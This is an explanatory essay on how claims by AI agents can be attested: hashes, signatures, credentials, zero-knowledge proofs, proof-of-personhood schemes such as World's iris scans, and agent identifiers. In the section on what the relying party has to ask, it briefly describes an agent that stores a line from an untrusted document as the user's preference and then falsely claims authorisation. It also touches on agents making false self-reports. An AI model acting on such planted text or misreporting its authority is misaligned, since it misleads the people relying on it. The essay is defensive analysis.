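# Proof of personhood and attestation for AI agents: what it would mean for a machine's claim to be witnessed

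## What it means to attest or witness a claim

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying goods or writing files, for a person or organisation (its principal). As they work, agents make claims, which are statements offered as true about the world, themselves or what they did. An attestation is a signed statement by an identifiable party or device that something is true. Attestations matter more now that agents run real transactions across organisational boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*).

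Suppose a bakery owner lets an agent spend up to 500 euros. The agent orders 420 euros' worth of flour and tells the supplier: "The owner authorised this order. I compared three suppliers. Yours is the cheapest." The supplier must decide whether to ship before any money arrives. The supplier is the relying party, the usual term for whoever must decide whether to act on a claim.

The message contains three claims, and they need different evidence. "The owner authorised this order" is a claim of authority, and its truth depends on something the owner did. "I compared three suppliers" is a claim about process, and its truth depends on what the agent did. "Yours is the cheapest" is a claim of fact about flour prices, which don't depend on the agent. Any one of them can be false while the others are true. The agent may have picked the cheapest supplier without asking anyone for a quote, or it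 may have compared all three for an owner who had withdrawn permission that morning.

The word "authorised" also has two readings. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for how agents could log in to services, separates them with two flags in the data an agent signs. One flag means the agent is acting within its mandate, a statement signed by a person limiting what the agent may do. The other means a person approved this specific action. The bakery owner set a limit and may never have heard of this supplier, so the agent's sentence is true if "authorised" means "within my limit" and false if it means "looked at and approved".

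### Hashes, signatures, credentials and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, the digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US standards institute's rules for federal agencies, requires that nobody can feasibly find either a message that produces a digest chosen in advance or two different messages with the same digest. If the supplier keeps the digest of the order and someone later changes 420 euros to 920, the altered order's digest won't match the one the supplier kept. A digest doesn't show who computed it, since anyone can run the function.

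A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret, while anyone may hold the matching public key. Signing software usually hashes the message and combines the digest with the private key. The recipient then checks the signature with the public key. The check should succeed only if the message is unchanged and the matching private key produced the signature. That assurance depends on the underlying mathematics. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to resist a large quantum computer. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, December 2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

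A credential is a signed statement about its holder that the holder can show to others. In the scheme of Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, a web standard, an issuer makes the claims, a holder keeps and presents them, and a verifier checks them. The bakery owner could issue the agent a credential that states the 500-euro limit and an expiry date. The supplier would still need to know whose key signed it. Anyone with a working key pair, NIST points out, can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate deals with this: a trusted party signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner. (Whether that owner is one real person, and not one of fifty accounts run by the same fraudster, is a further matter, which proof-of-personhood systems address.)

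A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the owner wants to hide the agent's spending limit, because a supplier who knows the agent can spend 500 euros has a reason to quote 499. The agent can prove "I hold a limit signed with the owner's key, and it is at least 420 euros". The supplier's software checks the proof and confirms that the statement is true without receiving the limit itself.

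### Why a false message verifies as well as a true one

For the purposes of a signature, a message is a string of bits. The check has the form

Verify(public key, message, signature) → valid or invalid

and the price of flour is not among its inputs. If the agent signs "Yours is the cheapest" and then signs "Yours is the most expensive of the three", both messages verify under the same key, though they cannot both be true when the quotes differ. Validity is the property of passing a formal check of this sort.

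Sporny and colleagues write in their standard that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) assesses the common mechanisms separately. A signature supports the claim that a specific key or identity signed the record, provided that the key was well protected, but does not establish the signer's intent, honesty or legal responsibility. A hash supports the claim that a record still matches an earlier digest, but not that the record was correct or complete to begin with.

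The same limit applies to more ambitious proofs. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents attach to selected actions a compact proof that the action meets a formal specification. This is stronger than a signature because it covers a property of the action as well as its origin. But somebody has to write the specification and supply the data. A proof that 420 is the lowest of three recorded quotes is still valid if the agent invented the other two.

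How much must a recipient add to get from a valid message to a justified belief? Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990), in *A Logic of Authentication*, answered with a small set of rules. Write P for the recipient, Q for the sender and X for the content of the message. For signed messages the rules run as follows:

- If P believes that a public key belongs to Q, and P sees X signed with the matching private key, then P may believe that Q said X.
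- If P believes that Q said X, and that X is fresh (nobody sent it before the current exchange), then P may believe that Q believes X.
- If P believes that Q believes X, and that Q has jurisdiction over X (Q is an authority on the matter), then P may believe X.

Checking a signature establishes only that Q said X. Showing that the statement is recent requires something more, such as a timestamp or a number used once, because last month's order still verifies if somebody sends it again. To get from what Q said to what Q believes, Burrows and colleagues assume in their logic that whoever says X believes X at the time, and they state that they make no attempt to deal with an untrustworthy party. That simplification was reasonable in 1990, when the messages in question were mostly about keys. Applied to an AI agent, it takes for granted that the agent is sincere, meaning that it believes or intends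 what its statement expresses.

Jurisdiction is a useful way to sort the bakery's claims. The owner has jurisdiction over the claim of authority, because the permission exists only if the owner grants it. A grant signed with the owner's key is therefore much stronger evidence than the agent's report of one. Each supplier has jurisdiction over its own quote. The agent's strongest case for jurisdiction is over the comparison, because if anyone made it, the agent did. But the agent is then reporting on its own work, and Brömme rates such self-reports as useful but insufficient.

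Even a signature made with the owner's key does not prove that the owner meant to sign the message. Schneier (2000), in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, argues that a signature proves only that the private key was in a computer when the computer calculated the signature. A rogue program can display one document and sign another, producing a mathematically valid signature on a text the signer never saw. Rivest similarly notes in the lecture slides *Issues in Cryptography* that "Alice is not a computer" and needs one to hold her key and sign for her. Agents widen the gap between what is signed and what the owner intended, because the software composes the message as well as signing it.

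### Four meanings of "witness"

When a speaker's own word is weak evidence for a claim, someone else's word can support it. "Witness" can mean four different things here, and a supplier who confuses them could trust an order too much.

A witness, in the most familiar sense, is a person who saw or heard an event and testifies about it. A clerk who heard the owner say "yes, order the flour" could testify to that in court and be questioned by the other side. Paper signatures depend on this kind of witness more than people suppose. Schneier notes that, with a few exceptions, a signed document is not enough to prove in court who signed it; the signer or handwriting experts have to testify to that, which is why people often have signatures notarised.

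A witness to a deed or will watches someone sign it, then adds their own signature to confirm only that the signing took place. The witness need not read the document, so a properly witnessed will can still list a house that the signer never owned.

A server can do something similar for a log. A transparency log is a public record where operators can add entries but nobody can remove one unnoticed. An independent server, also called a witness, checks the log's current state against the state it saw before, then countersigns it. If the bakery's order is in the log, the countersignature is evidence that nobody has since rewritten the entry, but the server does not contact the other suppliers to check what the entry says about flour.

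These three have independence, observation and accountability in common. Each is separate from the speaker, each observed something, and someone answers for a false report, whether the clerk in court, the person who signed the will as witness, or the server's operator. What they observed differs a great deal, and only the clerk can speak to what the owner said. Independence also takes some checking. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, trace each record back to its set of original sources, R, and treat records u and v as independent only if both sets are non-empty and have no member in common:

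Rᵤ ≠ ∅, Rᵥ ≠ ∅ and Rᵤ ∩ Rᵥ = ∅

Three summaries of one web page therefore count once. Similarly, three countersigning servers that one company controls offer the supplier little more than one server would.

In cryptography, a witness is a piece of data. A zero-knowledge proof involves a public statement x, a secret input w, and a fixed calculation R(x, w) that outputs yes or no. The prover shows that it knows some w for which R(x, w) is yes, without revealing w, and cryptographers call w the witness. In the proof about the hidden spending limit, x contains the order's amount and the owner's public key, and w is the signed limit. (He and Yu use "decision witness" in a related way, for a data record of why their software allowed a statement.) Ordinarily, a witness is an independent party who observed the matter and can be questioned and held to account. A zero-knowledge proof may be excellent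 evidence, but it provides no witness of that kind, because w is data that the prover holds and keeps hidden.

### What the relying party has to ask

Technical standards leave the recipient to decide whether to rely on a claim. In the scheme of Sporny and colleagues, a verifier confirms that a credential is authentic and current, then applies its own rules to the issuer, the subject and the claims before relying on those claims. For the flour supplier, that decision involves five questions.

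1. Who stands behind the claim? A signature leads to a key, a certificate leads from the key to an owner, and a mandate shows what that owner permitted. Lampson and colleagues, in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, define authentication as answering "Who said this?" and keep it apart from authorisation, which concerns whether the access rules allow the request. The agent's own valid signature settles nothing about the 500 euros.

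2. What produced it? Present mechanisms authenticate the container of an agent's identity, such as a token or certificate, and not its content, by which Otsuka and colleagues mean the model, its instructions and the intent behind its next step. The content can go wrong without anyone lying. He and Yu describe an agent that reads an untrusted document, stores a line from it as the user's preference, and later announces: "You asked me to share this information publicly." "The owner authorised this order" could have the same kind of origin. In their 24 hand-written test cases, a rule that merely labelled sources let through 18 of 19 unsafe statements, while their fuller check on what supports each statement let through none and kept all five supported ones. The cases tested the rules and not a working language model.

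3. What record exists, and who wrote it? Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, hold that a claim is ready for checking only when it specifies a policy, the actions and period covered, the records with their writers, and a rule for deciding. "I compared three suppliers" specifies none of these. Their teaching example concerns a firm which states that a person approves every external email. For one email the agent's log shows a confirmation in a chat window, but the complete log of the separate authorisation server holds no matching approval, and that single email contradicts the claim. Had the server's log been lost, the verdict for that email would have been "undecidable".

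4. Is it true? Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, sorts agents' claims by their ground: measurement, inference, analogy or citation. Three quoted prices are measurements, which a checker can compare with the source records, and "cheapest" is an inference, which a checker can replay. The method does not stop someone from fabricating a price list at an address they control. Nor does it widen the claim: the lowest of three quotes may be well above the market.

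5. Who answers if it is not? Records alone cannot settle this. Zhao and colleagues put legal responsibility out of their reach, along with what an approver understood or intended. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and an agent has no legal personhood of its own. The supplier needs the name of a person or a company that will pay.

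A supplier will not work through all of this for every order of flour. Schneier accepts that some transactions are too small for the weaknesses of signatures to matter, and a 420-euro order from a bakery that has always paid its bills may well be one of them.

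## How a system checks that there is one real person

Suppose the flour supplier offers each new customer one free sack. A fraudster who opens fifty accounts can collect fifty sacks, even if every account has a valid key and signs its orders correctly. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the same system. It need not reveal who the person is, because the supplier can give out the sacks fairly knowing only that each customer is a person who has not had one before.

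### Tests that AI now passes

Websites have long tried to keep software out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Even a perfect puzzle would not protect the sacks, because one person can solve it fifty times, as the organisers of a 2016 session at the CCC, a German hackers' congress, pointed out. The fraudster can also use bots that pass the puzzles to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent each, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a proposal by researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and elsewhere.

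Software can now solve these puzzles without paid human solvers. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes a program that solved every image puzzle it was given by Google's widely used system, where earlier programs had solved about 70%. Conversation is no better as a test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then picked the one they thought was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it 73% of the time. Much stronger models have come out since.

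Seeing a face on a screen does not prove that a real person is there either. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that World, a company-backed identity project that scans people's irises, now uses the case to advertise a check for Zoom calls.

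Adler and colleagues therefore rely on two things they say AI systems cannot do: pass as a person offline and break state-of-the-art cryptography. The issuer of a credential checks for a person once, with some step in the physical world, and the holder can then use cryptography to prove the result to any number of websites. The first assumption still looks safe, but the second needs more care than it did in 2024, given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026.

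### From pseudonym parties to personhood credentials

In *Is-A-Person Credentials*, Finney (1993) imagined an agency that takes a person's thumbprint, checks that it has not seen that thumb before, and signs one public key for the person. The person multiplies the value to be signed by a random number beforehand and divides that number out after the agency has signed. The signature remains valid, but the agency cannot tell which key belongs to which thumb. However, each person has only one certified key, so anyone can link everything the person signs with it, on every site.

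Ford and Strauss (2008) argued in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* that anonymous accounts are a problem because they are disposable. They compared the internet to a masked ball. The hosts can throw out a misbehaving guest without unmasking him, but this works only if they admit no latecomers, because otherwise he can return in a different costume. Online, a banned user can always return with a new account.

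Ford and Strauss proposed the pseudonym party as a remedy. On one day each year, people gather locally, and everyone who attends receives a certificate and a hand stamp that takes a few days to wear off. The certificate lets its holder open one account at each participating service. Ford and Strauss relied on physical presence because people can hold several credit cards, phone numbers and passports, or none, but everyone has one body, which can be in only one place at a time. They expected the parties to cost about as much per person as elections, which cost $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries.

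In the 2008 scheme, the certificate was a login name and password for a server that the organisers ran. The server had no record of anyone's name, but it could link accounts that belonged to the same certificate. Dishonest organisers could also print extra certificates for themselves. In *Proof-of-Personhood* (2017), Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues replaced the password with a cryptographic token and divided the organisers' power among several people. They wanted a cryptocurrency in which each person, rather than each computer or coin, had an equal chance of creating new money.

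Adler and colleagues turned this line of work into a general specification. A personhood credential, in their definition, has to meet two requirements:

- **A credential limit.** An issuer gives each person at most one credential. It checks for earlier enrolment, and it makes credentials expire or asks holders to confirm themselves again from time to time, so that stolen or sold ones lose their use.
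- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service. The issuer cannot trace where people use their credentials, and services cannot match up their users, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

The limit applies per issuer, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers because a single one could dictate terms to everybody and would hold data on them all. Having several issuers allows some duplication. If the flour supplier accepts credentials from three issuers, the fraudster can obtain three sacks, which is still far fewer than fifty.

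### Four ways to enrol

An issuer can check that there is one real person in four main ways: by attendance at an event, other people's word, a government document or a part of the body. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) compares the approaches on inclusion, equality, security and privacy, and admits that such a comparison is partly subjective.

In the procedure of Borge and colleagues, the check takes place at an in-person event. The organisers publish the place, the date, the time the doors close and the date tokens expire. Each attendee's software creates a key pair for this event alone. After the doors close, people may leave but nobody may enter. Attendees then file past the organisers, and each organiser records the attendee's public key and stamps the attendee with ink. The attendees go on into a second room and cannot return. Observers film the event. At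 the end, the organisers' servers jointly sign a transcript containing the list of public keys and a digest of the video.

Attendees give no names and may cover their faces. The only records are the list of keys and the film. Attendees have to trust that at least one organiser and one server are honest, without knowing which. The event excludes anyone who cannot come at the set time, such as a nurse on shift or a person too ill to travel. Events in different towns also have to be close enough in time that nobody can attend two.

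In social vouching, existing members confirm that they know a newcomer and that the newcomer has no other account. The system records who vouched for whom, and software searches those records for suspicious clusters of accounts. A fraudster can create a thousand accounts that vouch for one another, but each link from these accounts to the rest of the network requires a real person to make a mistake or take a bribe.

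*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth and colleagues, 2020) reviews proof-of-personhood protocols that try to resist Sybil attacks, work without a central authority, and protect privacy. Doing all three is difficult. Protocols that rely on who knows whom create a sensitive record and exclude people with no acquaintances in the network. Members must also trust each other not to cheat in small ways. Ford and Strauss observed that looking for clusters can restrain a large attack but does little where everyone has a reason to keep one extra account. That reason often exists here because all but one of the reviewed protocols pay, or aim to pay, members a basic income in cryptocurrency, so a second account brings a second income.

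**A government document.** The chip in a modern passport contains data signed by the issuing state. The holder's phone reads the chip and produces a zero-knowledge proof that a state signed the data, without revealing the holder's name or passport number. IPTF, a privacy group at the Ethereum blockchain project, lists ZKPassport and Anon Aadhaar, which is for India's national identity system, as deployments. The credential issuer needs to store only a value that lets it recognise the same document next time. A state could also issue credentials itself. Adler and colleagues suggest one for each holder of a tax number, designed so that the state cannot track its use.

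The relying party has to trust the state not to invent citizens. Dual nationals may hold two passports, and stateless people have none. A selfie with an identity card is much weaker evidence than the signed chip in a passport, because AI can generate the picture and criminals can buy photos of real people holding up their passports.

World is the largest project that uses iris scans to check that each person enrolls only once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and the company Tools for Humanity built it around the Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises. Software converts the texture of each iris into a string of bits, called the iris code, and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If none is a close match, the person receives a World ID.

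A signed copy of the face image stays on the user's phone. The iris codes have to be stored elsewhere, because the system must compare each newcomer's code with them. World uses secure multiparty computation for this. Several servers each hold a random-looking share of the data and together work out whether two codes are similar, but no single server sees the codes. Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, reached 4.29 billion comparisons per second with three parties that had eight graphics processors each, enough to search the codes of 20 million people in well under a second. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the engineering company Nethermind stores the data and runs the computation with three universities, and World's own organisations operate none of the servers. Users have to trust those operators not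 to combine their shares, and everyone else has to trust that the Orbs photograph real eyes.

By July 2026 Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, according to Eightco (2026), a company that invests in World's token and so has an interest in the figure. Eightco also said that over 39 million people had "joined" the network, so more than half of them had not been through an Orb. The verified total had grown modestly from the 16.9 million that Eightco (2025) reported in September 2025, alongside a target of 8 billion. In April 2026, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that only about 1.1 million users were in North America.

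### Using a credential only once

Whichever route a person takes, the supplier must then recognise a returning customer without knowing who the customer is. A hash function, H, and a zero-knowledge proof are enough to do this.

1. At enrolment, the customer's phone picks a long random secret s and sends the issuer only H(s). Once the issuer is satisfied that the person is real and new, it adds H(s) to a public list.
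2. At the supplier's site, the phone receives a label for the occasion, the context, such as "flour supplier, free sack". It computes n = H(s, context). Cryptographers call n a nullifier.
3. The phone sends n with a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know a secret s such that H(s) is on the list and n = H(s, context)."
4. The site checks the proof and looks for n among the values it has already stored. If n is new, the site stores it and sends the sack. If n is there, the site refuses.

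A second attempt fails because the same s and the same context always hash to the same n, which the site already has. To get a different value n′ accepted, the fraudster would need a secret s′ for which H(s′) is on the list and n′ = H(s′, context). The fraudster has only one secret whose hash is on the list, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to find a different secret with the same digest. A second sack therefore requires a second enrolment or somebody else's secret.

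Now suppose the customer also joins a patients' forum. The supplier holds n₁ = H(s, "free sack") and the forum holds n₂ = H(s, "forum"). To anyone who lacks s, these look like two unrelated random strings. The only way to test whether they come from the same person is to guess s, and a 256-bit secret has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The issuer is no better off, because it holds H(s), from which it can compute neither s nor n. The proofs don't help anyone either, since they reveal only that the person is somewhere on the list. (On a list of three people, of course, that says quite a lot.)

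Semaphore, an open-source protocol for anonymous group membership, works this way. Its nullifier is a hash of a context and the user's private key. Borge and colleagues had earlier achieved a similar effect with a linkable ring signature. Anyone can confirm that a member of the group made such a signature, but not which member. Checking the signature also produces a tag that is always the same for a given member at a given service.

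The protection depends on two choices that are easy to get wrong, one of which is the secret, s. If s were a passport number, a company could compute H(number, "forum") for every possible passport number and find the one that matches. One remedy is for a committee of servers to add its own key to the calculation, while the user disguises the input so that the servers don't see it. *Module nullifier* on Docs.rs documents something like this in World's current code. This stops outsiders from guessing, but the committee has to stay online and fend off floods of requests.

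The other choice is the context, and IPTF warns that too broad a context makes people linkable across services, while too narrow a context stops the limit from working. If the supplier and the forum both used the context "website", they would receive the same n for the same person and could match their users. If the supplier put the current minute into the context, the fraudster could collect a sack every minute. In IPTF's example, a service that allows one session per person per day puts its own name, the action and the date into the context. World's fourth version, from April 2026, introduced single-use nullifiers to prevent matching across sites, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

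Even if both choices are right, the mathematics hides only what the credential would otherwise reveal. Adler and colleagues note that sites can still recognise people by their browsers. Someone who seizes the phone and extracts s can also compute the person's pseudonym n for the supplier, the forum and every other service, and look up each account.

### How often an iris scan refuses an honest newcomer

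The once-per-person check assumes that nobody is on the list twice. For iris scans, that depends on how well software can distinguish a new eye from one already enrolled. If it wrongly matches an honest newcomer to somebody on the list, which is called a false match, the system turns the newcomer away. A false non-match lets a cheat enrol again unrecognised.

Let f be the probability of a false match in one comparison, and N the number of people enrolled. A newcomer gets through one comparison with probability 1 − f. Treating the comparisons as independent, the newcomer gets through all N with probability (1 − f)ᴺ. The chance of a wrongful refusal is therefore

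1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

which is close to N × f as long as that product is small. The table shows what this means for N = 20 million, slightly more than World's current enrolment.

| False-match rate f | Chance that the next honest person is refused | Honest people refused on the way to 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18% | about 2 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2% | about 200,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.002% | about 200 |

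An error rate of one in a billion would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but here it would turn away one honest person in fifty. That share grows as more people enroll. At World's target of 8 billion people, even a rate of 10⁻¹² would refuse about 0.8% of newcomers.

Iris recognition makes far fewer false matches than other methods, and Daugman (2023) explains why in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*. His software turns an iris into 2,048 bits and measures the fraction of bits on which two codes disagree. Codes from different eyes disagree on about half, much as two series of coin tosses would. Neighbouring bits tend to be alike, so a code has only as much randomness as about 245 tosses. The chance of fewer than 30% heads in 245 tosses is below one in a billion, so software can accept two codes as a match when up to 30% of their bits disagree and still make very few false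 matches. Daugman predicted a false match rate of one in 1.1 billion at that threshold, and US government trials measured one in 2 billion. For faces, he gives one in 1,000 as a good benchmark. At that rate, at least one false match is more likely than not in a group of only 38 people.

Using both eyes helps a great deal, but how to combine them is a real choice. Early in the project World made a cautious estimate for a single eye outdoors: a false-match rate of 10⁻⁶ and a false non-match rate of 0.5%. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of an older World white paper, considers two rules:

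- If software reports a match only when both eyes match, the false-match rate falls to 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², the last row of the table. But a cheat now escapes if either eye goes unrecognised, which happens about 1% of the time.
- If one matching eye is enough, a cheat escapes only when both eyes go unrecognised, about once in 40,000 attempts. The false-match rate doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁶, however, and with 20 million people enrolled practically every honest newcomer is refused.

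World concluded that, to enrol billions of people, it had to require both eyes to match before rejecting someone as a duplicate. A growing system thus accepts more cheats to avoid shutting out honest people. Under a given matching rule, however, a cheat's chance of enrolling twice does not rise as more people join, because only the cheat's own earlier entry could reveal the duplicate.

The published measurements support the lower rates only in part. World's own *IRIS Performance Card* reports that the company's software missed fewer than one true match in 10,000 at a false-match rate of 10⁻⁶. The test used Orb images of 98 people, mostly paid participants, and made about 2.6 million comparisons, so a rate of one in a million amounts to two or three false matches. The test cannot directly measure a rate of 10⁻¹², which comes from multiplying the rates for two eyes. Daugman supports multiplying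 them, since he finds that a person's two iris codes are almost completely independent.

Larger tests give worse results. In May 2026 NIST published figures for one vendor's software, searching a database of 500,000 people with both eyes. At a setting where one honest newcomer in 1,000 would be falsely matched, the software missed 0.6% of people who were in the database. One false match per 1,000 searches of 500,000 people implies an f of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If that rate held in a database of 20 million, the software would refuse about 4% of honest newcomers. An operator could choose a stricter setting, which seems to add few misses when both eyes are used. Moving from one false match in 100 searches to one in 1,000 raised the misses only from 0.5% to 0.6%. With a single eye, the same change raised them from 1.2% to 11.3%.

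### Sale, rental and coercion

Even if enrolment works perfectly and each person has one credential, a fraudster can pay fifty people for theirs. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge wherever a credential works without limits, where people would pass the check with their own credential and hand the verified account to a bot. Demand already exists. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate, as of 2022, that the underground trade in account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year.

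A limit on uses per service is the most effective reply, because it changes the fraudster's costs. Without it, one rented credential could open any number of accounts. With it, fifty free sacks require fifty willing people, and the fraud pays only if a sack is worth more than the rent. Adler and colleagues are candid that this reduces the scale of deception without ending it. Someone can still hand their one verified dating profile to an AI system that runs a romance scam, but the scam has one profile to work with where it might have had hundreds. (People may also lend their proof openly to an agent that works for them, which raises questions of delegated authority.)

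Expiry dates and repeated checks make a sold credential worth less. World's product for Zoom compares the face image from the Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the video call, so a buyer who holds only the seller's phone should fail. But a seller who is paid enough can come back for each check. Torpey reports that one check keeps the "Human" badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, which employers can extend to 30 days. A longer period is more convenient for staff but gives a person who takes over the account more time to use it.

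Coercion is harder to prevent than sale, because software can't distinguish a credential controlled by a violent partner or an employer from one that its owner uses freely. *SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023), a survey of online identity systems, calls resistance to coercion highly relevant but hard to achieve by technical means. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) offers a partial solution for voting, in which a voter gives the coercer a fake credential. The system accepts the vote but silently leaves it out of the count, so the coercer never learns that the credential was fake. This works in elections because nobody sees what happens to a single vote, but it would not help with the free sack of flour, because a coercer who receives no flour knows that something is wrong.

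### Regulators, privacy and exclusion

World has met the strongest official resistance, and Torpey lists the main orders. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told the project to stop scanning in May 2024 and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data from the country, ruling that the project had induced people to consent by giving them its cryptocurrency. The Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 for a similar reason. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against it.

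World's reply is mostly technical. Tiago Sada, its chief product officer, says people understand that they don't have to hand their photos to Altman or anyone at World, and points to the project's open-source code. The face image stays on the phone, and the iris codes exist only as shares on other organisations' servers. This partly answers Hong Kong's objection about how much data the project collects. It does not address the rulings in Kenya and the Philippines, which concern whether people agreed freely. If a payment persuaded a poor person to look into the Orb, protecting the data well does not make that person's consent any freer.

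The privacy objection applies to any company that collects iris data. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, points out that iris patterns are permanent, so nobody can replace them after a leak as they would a password. It considers even a leak of hashed or derived iris data dangerous. Splitting the data among several operators makes a leak less likely, because a thief has to break into more than one of them, but people still can't replace their iris patterns if the data leaks. Ford and Strauss's parties avoid this risk because the organisers record only that a person was present. They are less convenient, though, because everyone has to come back every year.

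Every route risks excluding people, and with iris scans the problem can be subtle. Daugman finds that the randomness in iris codes varies between ethnic groups, from about 225 to 265 bits, and measures 228 bits in a West African database. His figures for a strict single-eye threshold imply that false matches are nearly 60 times as frequent at 225 bits as at 265. If one threshold applies to everyone, honest people from some groups will be wrongly refused far more often than those from others. Using both eyes makes such refusals rare for all groups, but they remain more common for some than for others.

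Adler and colleagues answer both objections by letting people choose how to verify themselves. Someone who will not scan their eyes could use a passport, and someone without a passport could attend an event. Ford and Strauss add that services can stay open to people without credentials and give verified users some privileges, such as a vote or freedom from waiting periods. Both replies assume that users can decline. Torpey reports that World's sales material for Zoom begins by offering to install an Orb on the employer's premises, where staff can have their eyes scanned. Employees may find it harder to refuse a scan offered through their employer than one offered in exchange for a few tokens.

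## How an agent gets an identity and authority from a person

A personhood credential can assure the flour supplier that a real person is behind an account. When an agent places an order, the supplier also needs to know which agent sent it and what the person allowed it to do. Many companies could not tell the supplier this. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations give their agents identities of their own, 45.6% run agents on shared API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another), and the rest lend agents the credentials of human staff. If an agent logs in as the bakery owner, the record looks the same as if the owner had placed the order.

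### What an agent's identifier names

A label such as "bakery-agent-7" can refer to any of five things.

| The identifier names | What can differ behind the same identifier |
|---|---|
| a key | the model, the instructions and even who holds the key |
| a running copy (one process on one machine) | what the process does next |
| a model version (one set of trained weights) | the instructions, the tools and the customer |
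| a configuration (a model with its instructions and tools) | which of possibly thousands of copies is acting |
| an operator (the person or company running the agent) | all of the software |

Suppose the agent cheats the supplier, and the supplier never wants to deal with it again. Blocking the key does little, because the operator can generate another in a fraction of a second. Blocking the running copy may be useless, because it may have shut down minutes after the order. Blocking the model version would turn away every honest customer whose agent uses the same model. The supplier wants to block the operator, which requires linking the software to a person or company.

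People are easier to identify than agents because each person has only one body, and Ford and Strauss based their pseudonym parties on this fact. Agents have no equivalent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with access can copy a model file, a packaged program or an API key any number of times, and that no cryptographic test can distinguish the copies. If two copies hold the same private key, both can sign validly as bakery-agent-7, even if one is ordering flour for the bakery and the other is ordering phones for a thief. Keeping the key in a chip that doesn't release it ties the identifier to one machine, but not to one program on it.

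Otsuka and colleagues describe a design that puts a digest of the model's parameters into the agent's identity record. Every update to the model then produces a new agent, and the owner has to reissue its permissions. Without such a digest, the operator can replace the model without anyone outside noticing. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated this by putting GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, behind an agent's unchanged key and certificate. Checks on the key and certificate stopped none of the swaps.

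### Keys, certificates, credentials and signed requests

The simplest identifier is a digest of the agent's public key, ID = H(public key), taken from a key pair the agent generates. Nguyen and Husain use this method. It requires no registry, and nobody can pick an identifier to match someone else's. Anyone can check that a signature comes from the key behind the identifier. But the identifier doesn't show who runs the agent, and anyone can easily make fifty of them. Replacing a lost or stolen key also produces a new identifier, so the agent loses its history with every supplier.

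Large companies that run thousands of copies of an agent at once often identify each running copy with a workload certificate. SPIFFE is an open standard for these certificates, and SPIRE is the software that issues them. Before issuing one, SPIRE checks details of the requesting process, such as its user account and the digest of its packaged software, against values the company has registered. A rogue program on the same machine therefore cannot simply request another program's certificate. The certificates expire quickly, and nobody has to enrol each copy by hand. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, runs such a system in production. They also describe a draft that adds a fresh signature to each request, covering its address, the time and a one-time number, so that a thief who intercepts the request cannot reuse it.

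*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines a decentralised identifier as a globally unique identifier that anyone can verify cryptographically and that needs no central registration authority. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) registers such identifiers for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Each agent has two key pairs. The person or company that set up the agent uses an administrative key to change the public record, while the agent signs its daily messages with an operational key. If someone steals the operational key, the administrator can replace it without changing the identifier.

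Credentials then describe the agent. In AgentDID, an issuer tests the agent before signing them. To confirm which model the agent uses, the issuer sends it a new prompt and checks the answer for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that some models put into their text. The issuer also makes trial calls to the agent's tools, runs benchmarks, and records the scores. The weakness is that these results describe the agent only on the day of the test.

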